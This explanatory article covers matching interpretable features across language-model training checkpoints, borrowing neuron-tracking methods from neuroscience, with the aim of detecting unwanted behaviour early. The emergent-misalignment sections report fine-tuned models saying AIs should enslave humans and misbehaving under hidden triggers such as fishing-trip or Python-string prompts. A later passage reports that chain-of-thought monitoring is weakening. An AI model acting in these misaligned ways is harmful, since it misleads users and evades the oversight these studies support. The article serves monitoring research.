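# Matching interpretable features across training checkpoints to detect emerging behaviours

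## What is being matched, and why

Matching features across training checkpoints is a technique for studying how a language model develops during training. Researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals. They break each copy's internal activity into thousands of simpler components called features, then work out which features in one copy correspond to which features in the next. This produces a record of what the model came to represent and when. The technique belongs to interpretability, the field that studies what neural networks compute internally. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, because researchers might be able to use the record to detect an unwanted behaviour developing before it appears in the model's answers.

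### Checkpoints, activations and features

A language model has a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and training changes them a little at every step. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one step. Pythia, a family of small open models, has public checkpoints from step 0, before any learning, to step 143,000. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) studied seven of these checkpoints in *Features have life history. And we should care*. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller and more specific dataset, also produces checkpoints, often only a few steps apart.

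A model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a vector, called an activation, for every token. In Pythia-160M, the smaller of the two models that Stecher and colleagues studied, an activation is a list of 768 numbers. These numbers seldom have a clear meaning on their own, since most respond to many unrelated things. A common explanation is that a model represents far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, which is possible because only a few concepts matter at any one token.

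A sparse autoencoder (SAE) relies on that last fact. It is a small network, separate from the language model, that learns to rebuild activations from a few pieces at a time. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of firing strengths $z$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

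ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, describe two ways of keeping $z$ sparse. One is to add a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training pushes down:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the firing strengths, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty per unit of firing. The alternative, a top-k rule, drops the penalty and sets all but the $k$ largest entries of $z$ to zero. Stecher and colleagues used $k = 32$ with 64 times as many features as the activation has entries, or 49,152 for Pythia-160M. At most one feature in about 1,500 can therefore fire on a given token.

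Each feature's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, together with a bias, determines when it fires. Its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, called its decoder direction, is the vector it adds to the rebuilt activation, scaled by how strongly it fires. The full set of features is called the dictionary. Training doesn't label the features, so a person or another language model later reads the passages on which a feature fires most strongly and proposes a description.

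A made-up case with only four dimensions shows the arithmetic. Suppose the token is the opening quotation mark in a line of code that stores a password, and three features fire on it:

| Feature | Firing strength | Decoder direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212, "computer code" | 5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (3, 4, 0, 0) |
| 4,017, "passwords and keys" | 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1.2, 1.6, 0) |
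| 9,530, "start of a quotation" | 1 | (0, 0, −0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, −0.6, 0.8) |
| Rebuilt activation | | | (3, 5.2, 1.0, 0.8) |

If the true activation is (3.1, 5.2, 0.9, 0.8), the reconstruction error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The firing strengths add up to 8, so with $\lambda = 0.01$ the sparsity penalty is 0.08 and the loss for this token is 0.10.

### Why the numbering does not carry over

If we train one dictionary on an early checkpoint and another on a later one, feature 4,017 in the first will almost certainly be unrelated to feature 4,017 in the second.

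The simplest reason is that the order of the features is arbitrary. In the table above, "computer code" and "passwords and keys" could swap numbers without changing the sum in the bottom row. Let $P$ be a matrix that shuffles the features. Replacing $W_{\text{enc}}$ with $PW_{\text{enc}}$, $b_{\text{enc}}$ with $Pb_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ with $W_{\text{dec}}P^{\top}$ turns $z$ into $Pz$. The reconstruction is then $W_{\text{dec}}P^{\top}Pz + b_{\text{dec}}$, which equals the old one because $P^{\top}P$ is the identity. The sum of the firing strengths does not change, and the top-k rule does not depend on order either. A dictionary of $M$ features therefore has $M!$ orderings with the same loss, and the one a training run reaches depends on the random numbers it started from.

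Sorting the features into a standard order would not be enough, because the activations themselves move as the model trains. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, prove that they move only slightly at each step under idealised conditions. If the gradient never exceeds $G$, and a change in the weights changes the activations by at most $L$ times as much, then a learning rate below $\epsilon/(LG)$ keeps each step's shift under $\epsilon$. But the bound still allows a shift of up to 10,000$\epsilon$ after 10,000 steps, and in practice the shifts do add up. Xu and colleagues found that decoder directions kept drifting after the features already had a recognisable meaning, and settled only late in training. Similarly, Stecher and colleagues found that at step 1,000 the features that would prove most persistent already fired on much the same tokens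 as at the end of training, but their directions bore almost no resemblance to the final ones.

In the four-dimensional example, "computer code" might have the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) at the later checkpoint, the same direction that "passwords and keys" had at the earlier one. Comparing directions alone would then wrongly match the earlier "passwords and keys" feature to the later "computer code" feature, with a cosine similarity of 1.

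The same movement is a problem for using one fixed dictionary throughout training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that an autoencoder fitted to the final checkpoint of Pythia-160M failed on early ones. This evidence is indirect because the paper decomposes the weights that turn the model's last activation into a prediction, not the activations themselves.

Sparse autoencoders also differ between fits when the model has not changed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), reported that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Each autoencoder finds one of many workable sets of features, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions against reading its output as "the" unique feature basis. Some apparent changes between two checkpoints therefore come from the fitting. Researchers can match features between separately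 trained autoencoders by comparing what the features fire on, as Stecher and colleagues do. They can also train a crosscoder, a single dictionary of features with a separate decoder for each checkpoint, so that each feature keeps the same number across checkpoints.

### What loss curves and behavioural tests miss

Matching features across checkpoints takes a lot of work, and developers already learn about a training run in two ways that seem easier, by plotting the loss and by asking the model questions.

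A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, averaged over a large amount of text, so it can hide improvements that affect few tokens. If a new ability lowers the loss by 2 units on one token in 10,000, the average falls by only 0.0002. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue that abrupt advances happen throughout training, and that the loss curve looks smooth because it sums many of them with different timings. They trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples by the shape of their individual loss curves, which recovered the positions of the digits. They could detect the skill of carrying a digit only when they also split each example's loss by the direction in which the weights were moving.

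The standard example of unwanted behaviour is emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw without mentioning it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans, 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to security flaws. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires that both the prompt and the harmful content lie outside the fine-tuning domain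 and that the change is not merely a loss of competence. Under this definition, a model that learned to give bad medical advice is not emergently misaligned just because it gives more bad medical advice.

The effect also develops over the course of training, which makes it a fair test for any method meant to give a warning. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on secure code in some runs and insecure code in others, and tested a checkpoint every 10 steps. The two kinds of run began to produce different code before step 40, but their measures of misalignment separated only after about step 40. The loss gives little warning of this because it measures how well the model predicts the insecure code, so a falling curve looks like successful training. Citing earlier work, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) say in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment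 During Supervised Finetuning* that loss and similar signals largely fail to detect the misalignment.

Behavioural tests detect emergent misalignment, but thorough ones require a lot of computation. Many studies have used from fewer than ten to around fifty questions and reported a single rate of misaligned answers. Domingues and colleagues show that models with nearly the same rate can misbehave in different ways. Their benchmark has 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, with ten sampled responses to each open-ended prompt and two other language models as judges. Testing one model can therefore require as many as 32,000 responses, and testing a run with thirty checkpoints can require close to a million.

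Even a large test covers only what its designers thought to ask, so a developer who runs only the usual questions can pass a model that is misaligned in other contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when they said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when they said it was a fishing trip. A model fine-tuned on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual questions, but 22.3% of the time when the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string.

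Developers can also read the reasoning models write before answering, but they should expect it to become weaker evidence. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch an AI system are weakening, based on its pre-deployment tests. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers conclude from two imperfect proxies that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

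Matching internal features still depends on which text is sampled. A feature shows up only on text that activates it, so a sample with no mention of fish might miss the poisoned recipes, just as the road-trip question did. But recording activations takes only one pass of the model over existing text, without generating answers or having a judge score them, so the sample can be large and need not consist of questions about harm.

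### Following known features and discovering unlisted ones

People track features over training either to follow the ones they already know matter or to find out which features matter. The tools for these two goals differ.

Nghiem and colleagues chose seven traits in advance, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy. For each trait, they gave the starting model instructions that embodied it and instructions that contradicted it, and took the difference between the two average activations as the trait's direction. At every checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction. This method needs no dictionary or matching, but it assumes that a direction keeps its meaning as the model changes. That is more plausible over a short fine-tuning run than over all of pretraining, given the drift that Xu and colleagues observed.

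A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may well be the wrong tool for detecting a known target. Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations. In one, which covered 113 yes-or-no tasks such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the raw activations. In the other, four simpler methods beat the SAE at detecting concepts from a list of 500. Their explanation is that the activation rebuilt by the SAE contains less information than the original, so a detector for a known concept gains nothing from using the SAE. They argue that the strength of SAEs is discovery, because an SAE's dictionary lists concepts that nobody had to name beforehand.

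*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) gives an example of discovery. Wang and colleagues applied a dictionary of 2.1 million features to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on incorrect advice, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased. They added the decoder direction of each of the top 1,000 to the model's activations to see whether misaligned answers followed, and kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly. The most effective was one they call a "toxic persona" feature, which a person would not think to look for in a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance. Once found, such a feature can be added to the list for the next run. Wang and colleagues report that this one sometimes predicted misalignment before their tests of sampled answers showed any.

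Wang and colleagues did not need to match features because they used the same dictionary on both sides of the comparison. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining because they hypothesised that the representations that matter for generalisation form at that stage. If so, one dictionary is enough. But if a concept first forms during fine-tuning, a dictionary that predates it has no entry for it. The way to find such a concept is to train a new dictionary on the later checkpoint and look for features with no counterpart in the old one.

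Finding new features this way depends on accurate matching. Someone following a single known feature can read the passages it fires on at each checkpoint and notice if the match is wrong, but someone looking for new features has to rely on the matching for all of them. With 49,152 features, a procedure that wrongly leaves 1% unmatched produces about 490 false new features at every checkpoint, and any feature that is actually new would be mixed in with them.

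## How neuroscientists track the same neuron across recording sessions

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they record from an animal's brain on several days. Their software often finds a few hundred neurons in each session and numbers them afresh, so neuron 57 on Monday may not be neuron 57 on Tuesday. Matching neurons across sessions is called registration. A missed match looks like one neuron falling silent and another becoming active, and a false match looks like a neuron that has changed what it responds to. Many laboratories study these changes, so they need to know how many of the changes they observe come from matching errors.

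### CellReg step by step

*Tracking the Same Neurons across Multiple Days in Ca2+ Imaging Data* (Sheintuch, Rubin et al., 2017) introduced CellReg, a program for calcium imaging, in which neurons contain a protein that glows when they are active and a microscope films them. Other software first identifies each neuron's footprint, the patch of pixels it occupies. CellReg uses only these footprints to match neurons across sessions and ignores when the neurons fired. With 435 citations, it is by far the most cited of the tracking tools surveyed in *Stars2Cells* (Peden-Asarch, Honan et al., 2026).

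The software first aligns the sessions, because the microscope's position changes slightly between them. It shifts and rotates each session's map of footprints to overlap as closely as possible with a reference session's map. Alignment errors affect every later step. The software's documentation, zivlab's *Cell registration across multiple sessions in large-scale calcium imaging data*, reports that versions 1.5.0 to 1.5.3 had an alignment fault that could make cells disappear from particular sessions. Anyone using those versions to study which neurons drop out over time could have mistaken these missing cells for real losses.

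CellReg then compares each cell with its neighbours in the other sessions, by default those whose centres lie within 20 micrometres (µm). For each pair, it measures the distance between the centres and the spatial correlation of the footprints, which is 1 if the footprints have the same shape and position.

Some of these pairs are one cell recorded twice, and the rest are different cells that happen to be close together. Nobody has labelled which are which, but the two groups have different distributions. Same-cell pairs cluster near a correlation of 1, while different-cell pairs spread over lower values. CellReg therefore fits the histogram of all pairs as a mixture of two curves. If $\pi$ is the share of pairs that are the same cell, and $f_{\text{same}}$ and $f_{\text{diff}}$ are the two curves, the density of pairs at similarity $s$ is

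$$h(s) = \pi f_{\text{same}}(s) + (1-\pi) f_{\text{diff}}(s)$$

CellReg fits a mixture of a lognormal curve, $f_{\text{same}}$, and a beta curve, $f_{\text{diff}}$, to one minus the correlation. It fits a similar mixture to the distances and keeps the model with the lower total of estimated false positives, estimated false negatives and misfit to the histogram.

Bayes' formula then gives the probability that a particular pair is the same cell:

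$$P(\text{same} \mid s) = \frac{\pi f_{\text{same}}(s)}{\pi f_{\text{same}}(s) + (1-\pi) f_{\text{diff}}(s)}$$

Suppose that 40% of neighbouring pairs are the same cell, and that at the similarity measured for one pair, the same-cell curve has a density of 1.5 and the different-cell curve 0.3. The numerator is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.60. The other term in the denominator is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the probability is 0.60 / 0.78, or about 0.77. CellReg's usual threshold is 0.5, so it would accept this pair. The probability also depends on how common true matches are. If only 10% of neighbouring pairs were the same cell, the same densities would give 0.15 / 0.42, or about 0.36, and CellReg would reject the pair.

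The last stage combines the pairs into a list of cells across all sessions. CellReg starts the list with every cell from the first session. It then takes the later sessions in order and adds each cell to the most similar entry if the probability is above the threshold, or starts a new entry if not. When two cells from one session match the same entry, CellReg keeps the better match there. Since these decisions depend on the order of the sessions, CellReg revises them in up to ten rounds of clustering. In each round it moves cells to entries that fit them better, splits off cells that no longer fit, and merges entries that have no session in common. A cell that is missing on Tuesday can still be matched between Monday and Wednesday, because the comparisons are not limited to consecutive days.

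### Where CellReg's error rates come from

Sheintuch and colleagues estimate error rates below 5% on recordings from the hippocampus and cortex of mice. Estimates of this kind come from the mixture itself. The false positive rate is the part of the different-cell curve on the accepted side of the threshold, and the false negative rate is the part of the same-cell curve on the rejected side. The method is practical because it doesn't require knowing the true identity of any cell, but the estimates are only as accurate as the fitted curves.

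Checking the matches requires data in which the cells' identities are known. Peden-Asarch and colleagues rebuilt CellReg in Python, confirmed that it matched cells as the original did on test data, and ran it on simulated cells. When the simulated sessions were well aligned, the error was below 5%, in line with the published figure. When cells moved more than 20 µm between sessions, their true partners fell outside the search radius, so the program could fit its same-cell curve only to chance pairings.

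Real recordings allow a weaker check. *The respective activation and silencing of striatal direct and indirect pathway neurons* describes two sets of deliberately wrong matches to compare with CellReg's. One randomly shuffles the matched neurons in one session. The other replaces each neuron with its closest neighbour, which is the harder comparison because a neighbour is the most likely wrong match. If a finding about individual neurons looks just as strong after this replacement, it does not depend on having tracked the right cells.

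### Matching on one kind of evidence and checking on another

Electrodes provide different evidence for matching neurons. A Neuropixels probe is a thin shank with hundreds of recording sites. When a nearby neuron fires, several sites detect a brief voltage change called a spike, whose shape and spread across the sites vary from neuron to neuron. A spike-sorting program uses these differences to group the spikes in a session into units, each of which is presumably one neuron.

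*Tracking neurons across days with high-density probes* (van Beest, Bimbard and colleagues, 2024) describes UnitMatch, which matches units by their average spike waveforms. UnitMatch splits each recording in half, which gives it pairs that the spike-sorting program has already identified as the same unit. It uses these pairs to estimate how similar two waveforms from one neuron usually are, compared with waveforms from neighbouring neurons. It then uses this estimate to pick likely matches between days, corrects for probe movement, and trains a classifier on six measures of similarity. The classifier gives every pair of units a match probability, and pairs above 0.5 count as matches.

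When Van Beest and colleagues tested UnitMatch on the two halves of one recording, it found 0.2% unexpected matches and missed 4.2% of the expected ones. Between consecutive days, it matched a median of 42% of units. They also applied it to experiments in which the probe was reinserted each day and had almost no chance of recording the same neuron again, and it still matched 1.9% of units. As a rough guide, if false matches were equally common in the ordinary recordings, they would account for about 1 match in 22.

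Van Beest and colleagues checked the matches mainly against the neurons' activity, which UnitMatch does not use. They measured the timing of each unit's spikes, its correlation with other neurons and, in visual cortex, its responses to natural images. For each measure they calculated the chance that a matched pair is more similar than an unmatched pair, which would be 0.5 if the matches were random. Across days this was 0.88 for spike timing, 0.92 for correlation with other neurons and 0.85 for responses to images. The same units compared within a single recording scored 0.94, 0.96 and 0.90, so the matches across days were close to the best that could be expected. The scores declined slowly as the time between recordings increased. The researchers point out that this could mean either that the matching became worse or that the neurons changed.

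Like UnitMatch, its successor *DeepUnitMatch* does not use neurons' activity to match them. Agarwal, Qiu and colleagues (2026) replace the hand-designed similarity measures with a deep neural network that uses only spike waveforms, and report that it outperforms current methods.

Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-day neuron tracking in high-density electrophysiology recordings using earth mover's distance*, match all the units from one day to those from another at once, minimising the total distance between matched units. This minimum total is the earth mover's distance. The distance between two units combines their physical separation with the difference in their waveforms. To test the method, Yuan and colleagues recorded from mice that viewed the same 112 images on different days and built a reference set of unit pairs with similar visual responses. The method recovered 84% of these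 pairs on average.

The earth mover's distance gives every unit in the smaller session a partner, whether or not a true one exists. Yuan and colleagues therefore discarded matches whose depths along the probe differed by more than 10 µm. On the reference pairs, the remaining matches were 99% accurate for recordings up to a week apart and 95% accurate at five to seven weeks. But the reference pairs made up only 29% of units, and by definition they included only units detected in both sessions. For units in general, Yuan and colleagues modelled the matches as a mixture of correct and incorrect ones and chose the threshold to give at least 70% accuracy. Up to 30% of these matches could therefore be wrong, compared with 1% to 5% for the reference pairs.

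The visual check is also less independent than it seems. Yuan and colleagues required reference pairs to lie within 30 µm of each other, and the method itself matches partly on position. They also used the reference pairs to choose how heavily to weight the waveforms.

### Matching by local geometry

Stars2Cells, a program Peden-Asarch and colleagues released in July 2026, uses only the position of each neuron's centre. The idea comes from astronomy, where software identifies the part of the sky in a photograph by comparing small groups of stars with a catalogue. Stars2Cells takes neurons in groups of four. The two farthest apart define an axis. The program measures the positions of the other two along and across this axis and divides them by its length, giving four numbers that stay the same if the whole image is shifted or rotated. For example, if the outer two are at (0, 0) and (10, 0)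 and the others are at (3, 4) and (6, 2), the numbers are 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2.

The program looks for groups with nearly the same four numbers in the other session. It finds the shift and rotation that fit most of these matches and drops the matches that don't fit. Each remaining match counts as a vote for the pairs of neurons it implies, and an assignment algorithm chooses the best overall pairing. To allow neurons to go unmatched, Peden-Asarch and colleagues add a dummy partner for each real neuron, with a fixed penalty equal to the median penalty of the pairs that received votes. The algorithm matches a neuron to a real partner only if that partner's penalty is lower than the dummy's. Without the dummies, it would find a partner even for a neuron that had dropped out of view.

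Stars2Cells' developers compared it with their version of CellReg in 1,262 simulated tests with 100 to 1,000 neurons. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of reported matches that are correct) with recall (the share of true matches found). Stars2Cells scored 98.4% and CellReg 36.0%. CellReg did no better when each simulated neuron kept the same footprint shape, so its errors came from the rotations, shifts and missing cells. The result shows that CellReg's error rate of below 5% does not hold under these conditions. It is weaker evidence that Stars2Cells would score 98.4% on real tissue, because its developers chose the simulated conditions and mostly tested the kinds of movement their program assumes.

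Peden-Asarch and colleagues also argue against using activity to match neurons at all. In one simulation, they matched 1,000 neurons by activity alone and got about 0.1% right, no better than chance. This is a poor argument because they generated each neuron's activity independently in every session, so there was no consistent pattern to match. Tests of UnitMatch show that real neurons keep recognisable patterns of activity across sessions. Their stronger argument is that matching neurons by similar activity makes it impossible to test whether that activity changed.

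Peden-Asarch and colleagues recorded six rats that pressed a lever for fentanyl and found that the share of neurons responding to a rewarded press did not differ significantly between drug concentrations. But between consecutive sessions, 52% to 57% of the tracked neurons switched between responding and not responding. Matching neurons by activity would have tended to pair responsive neurons with each other and hidden most of this turnover. Random false matches, however, would have produced the same apparent turnover even in a stable population. The researchers reject this explanation because, at the error rate from their simulations, a stable population would have shown about 94% agreement between sessions. Their conclusion therefore depends on the simulated error rate being roughly right for real rats.

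### How many neurons researchers can follow

Even good methods lose many neurons. *CaImAn an open source tool for scalable calcium imaging data analysis* reports an example from mouse cortex over six days, in which the software found 686 distinct components (probable neurons). Of these, 162 appeared in all six sessions, 172 in only one, and the other 352 in two to five. In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (2026), which covers 47 days and thousands of neurons per mouse, the registration algorithm tracked about half of the cells between any two sessions and roughly 100/N% across N sessions. Muysers, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules*, tracked a larger share in mice that had already learned a maze task.

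| Study | Number of sessions | Tracked between two sessions | Tracked across all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muysers and colleagues | 13 | 82.9% from one day to the next | 47.8% |
| Peden-Asarch and colleagues | 4 | 69% to 77% at each step | 41.6% of the first session's neurons |
| *CaImAn* | 6 | not given | 36% of the first session's components |
| *Coordinated Representational Drift* | N | about 50% | about 100/N% |

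Some neurons are evidently much easier to follow across sessions than others, either because they stay active or because the software detects them more reliably. If every neuron in the maze experiment had the same independent 82.9% chance of being tracked from one session to the next, only about 11% would have lasted through all 13 sessions, but more than four times as many did. Similarly, a constant 50% loss per session would leave 3% of cells after six sessions, while the 1/N pattern leaves 17%.

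The percentages also mix real changes with failures of detection and matching. In calcium imaging, a silent neuron may be invisible, so Peden-Asarch and colleagues treat their 41.6% as a lower bound on the share of neurons that persisted. Missed matches also lower the yield, but false matches raise it, so a higher yield on real recordings does not by itself show that a method is more accurate.

### What carries over to features

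Nobody appears to have applied the error models of CellReg or UnitMatch to sparse autoencoder features, but three parts of the neuroscience methods look useful. The first is a match probability for each pair. A similarity of 0.8 means little until we know how often unrelated features are that similar, and a mixture model fitted to feature similarities could estimate this.

Feature matching also needs to allow a feature to have no partner. A method that always pairs every feature in two dictionaries of 49,152 features each would show no births or deaths, however much the model had changed. Adding a dummy partner or a similarity threshold avoids this, but the number of births detected then depends directly on the penalty for matching to the dummy or on the threshold.

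The third useful practice is to check matches against evidence that wasn't used to make them. A researcher who matches features by their activation profiles could check whether the decoder directions also agree, or whether adding each feature to its own model changes the answers in a similar way. Comparing activation profiles on new text is a weaker check, because it tests whether the original sample was large enough but still relies on the same kind of evidence. Decoder directions are of little use early in pretraining. Stecher and colleagues found that the directions of persistent features at that stage were almost unrelated to their final ones.

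The objection to matching neurons by activity also applies to matching features across checkpoints. If two features match only when they fire on the same tokens, a feature that starts to fire on very different text will look like one feature disappearing and another appearing. The matching rule therefore limits how much functional drift can be detected.

The most important difference between neurons and features is that a neuron has a physical location. Its cell body hardly moves, so CellReg can ignore any cell more than 20 µm away. A feature has a direction, but the activations around it shift as the model trains, so closeness between features at two checkpoints is much weaker evidence of a match. A geometric approach like that of Stars2Cells might help, because rotating all the activations together would not change the angles between decoder directions. However, training can do more than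 rotate the activations, and Stars2Cells assumes that the tissue does not stretch or bend much.

A neuron is also a physical object, so two recordings either show the same one or they don't, even if nobody can tell which. A feature, by contrast, exists only as part of a fitted dictionary. If one dictionary has a feature for passwords and another has separate features for passwords and encryption keys, there may be no fact about which of the two is the original feature. Spike-sorted units are also partly products of a fit, and Yuan and colleagues note that only about 60–70% of them reappear when the sorting is run again. Sparse autoencoder features vary similarly with the training seed, which suggests measuring how well two dictionaries from the same checkpoint match before interpreting a comparison of different checkpoints.

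Researchers can run every checkpoint of a language model on identical text, which gives them a great advantage over neuroscientists. Two mice, or one mouse on two days, will never process an image in exactly the same way, because attention, movement and recent experience all affect the response. A checkpoint produces essentially the same activations every time it is given the same text, so researchers can compare two features token by token.

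Researchers can also collect more data from model checkpoints much more easily than from a brain. Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv (2022), in *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity*, found that in 20-minute recordings from the mouse hippocampus, neurons tuned to the animal's position were active in fewer than 1% of the 50-millisecond intervals while the animal ran. Each neuron had about 27 active intervals on average. Once a session is over, neuroscientists cannot collect more data from the brain as it was that day. When a model feature fires too rarely to match with confidence, researchers can run more text through both checkpoints, including text chosen because it is likely to activate the feature.

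The number of items to match is a practical obstacle. Peden-Asarch and colleagues tested Stars2Cells on at most 1,000 neurons per session. *Density-based longitudinal neuron tracking in high-density electrophysiological recordings* reports that UnitMatch ran out of memory on a computer with 64 GB for two rats, which had 14,748 and 16,607 units in total. Two dictionaries of 49,152 features each have about 2.4 billion possible pairs, so a method for matching features would have to narrow down the candidates before calculating detailed match probabilities.

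## Choosing checkpoints and carrying one dictionary forward

Two simple methods avoid comparing billions of feature pairs. One applies a single dictionary, trained on the starting model, to every later checkpoint. The other trains a new dictionary at each checkpoint, starting from the previous dictionary, so each feature keeps its number. As with more elaborate methods, the results depend on which checkpoints, layer and text the researcher chooses.

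### Spacing the checkpoints

A feature that appears and vanishes between two checkpoints goes undetected, so checkpoints should be closest together where the model changes fastest, which in pretraining is near the beginning. Stecher and colleagues found that the number of new features per training step fell about 40-fold in the first 1% of training and another 10-fold over the rest. The uneven spacing of their checkpoints may explain part of this fall. The first two are 1,000 steps apart and the third comes 9,000 steps later, so the same number of new features in both intervals would produce a ninefold fall in the rate.

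*Learning to Read Out* gives separate evidence from the weights that turn a model's last activation into a prediction. In three Pythia models, several kinds of change in these weights coincided between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. The study used 32 checkpoints, 20 of them before step 10,000. In its main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of features were strong early and then faded. In a second dictionary, fitted to 32 checkpoints starting at step 256, the share was 0.02%. The second dictionary did not learn these features, even though the main one shows them still fading after step 256.

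Activation similarity can show which checkpoints to choose before anyone trains a dictionary. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) ran the same sentences through many checkpoints and calculated the average cosine similarity of the activations for every pair. A grid of these similarities shows long stretches of little change separated by sudden breaks. They used the grid and accuracy on a grammar test to choose four checkpoints per model. In OLMo-1B, another small open model, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens of training, but the activations kept changing.

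Accuracy can also lag behind the internal change. *Learning to Read Out* reports that by step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a simple classifier could predict almost perfectly from the last activation whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. A researcher who chose checkpoints by accuracy alone would have started after this change had already happened.

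A simple rule would be to keep a checkpoint whenever its similarity to the last one kept falls below a threshold such as 0.95. The researcher should subtract the average activation first, because a large component shared by all tokens can make very different checkpoints look alike. In an extreme case, Xu and colleagues found that even activations for unrelated tokens had a cosine similarity close to 1 early in the training of one small GPT-2 model.

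Fine-tuning checkpoints need to be much closer together. In Betley and colleagues' runs, misalignment separated from the control after about step 40. If checkpoints were saved every 50 steps, the first one after the start would come too late to show what preceded the separation. Saving them every 10 steps allows a few readings before that point.

### Choosing the layer and the text

Bayazit and colleagues used the middle layer, citing earlier work that found middle layers hold more abstract information about language, while early layers mostly process the input and late layers prepare the prediction. The middle layer is a sensible default, but results from one layer may not hold at another. Stecher and colleagues found 51 especially persistent features in Pythia-160M, of which 29 were at layer 2, 16 at layer 5, 6 at layer 8 and none at layer 11.

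The sample text has to be the same at every checkpoint, or a change in the text could look like a change in the model. It also has to include material that would reveal the feared behaviour. Stecher and colleagues used 20,000 tokens of general text and counted a feature as alive only if it fired on at least 0.5% of them, which is 100 tokens. A feature for poisoned recipes would count as dead in such a sample unless the sample contained enough of them. If 1% of the tokens were about poisoned recipes, the feature would have to fire on at least half of those to count as alive. A separate sample of risky text, with its own threshold, avoids this problem.

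The text used to train the dictionary also matters. Bayazit and colleagues took 400 million tokens from each model's pretraining data, which suits a study of pretraining. For a study of fine-tuning, the text should also include the fine-tuning data, because a dictionary is unlikely to learn a feature for something that rarely appears in its training text.

### Freezing the first dictionary

With a frozen dictionary, each feature has the same encoder weights and decoder direction at every checkpoint. If a feature's activation on the same text changes between checkpoints, the model must have changed. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o this way.

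If the model later learns a concept that the frozen dictionary has no entry for, the dictionary approximates it with old features or leaves it in the reconstruction error. A feature may also stop activating even though the model still represents the concept, because the concept's direction has changed and the old encoder no longer detects it.

Rising reconstruction error is the main sign that a dictionary has gone stale. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, derive the cost for a simplified autoencoder that keeps the $k$ directions in which activations vary most and has no sparsity rule. Let $\Sigma_t$ be the covariance matrix of the activations at checkpoint $t$. Let $P_t$ be the projection onto the best $k$ directions at that checkpoint, and $P_0$ the projection onto the best $k$ at the start. The extra error from keeping the old directions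 is

$$S(t) = \mathrm{tr}\left[(P_t - P_0)\,\Sigma_t\right] \ge 0$$

For example, suppose activations have two dimensions, with a variance of 9 along their main axis and 1 across it. An autoencoder that keeps only the main axis has an error of 1. If training then turns the axis by 30 degrees, the old direction leaves an error of 9 sin² 30° + cos² 30° = 2.25 + 0.75 = 3. A refitted autoencoder would still have an error of 1, so the stale direction adds 2 to the error.

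Error can also rise because the new activations are harder for any dictionary to reconstruct. To separate the two causes, a researcher can adapt a copy of the dictionary to the later checkpoint and see how much of the error disappears. Gupte and colleagues did this with Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, which they trained for five rounds on text generated by the previous round's model. They gave control copies the same amount of training on real text. On Pythia, the frozen dictionaries fitted the models trained on generated text worse with each round, relative to the controls. Adapting the dictionaries removed most of this gap. On Gemma, the loss of fit was largest at the deepest of the three layers tested.

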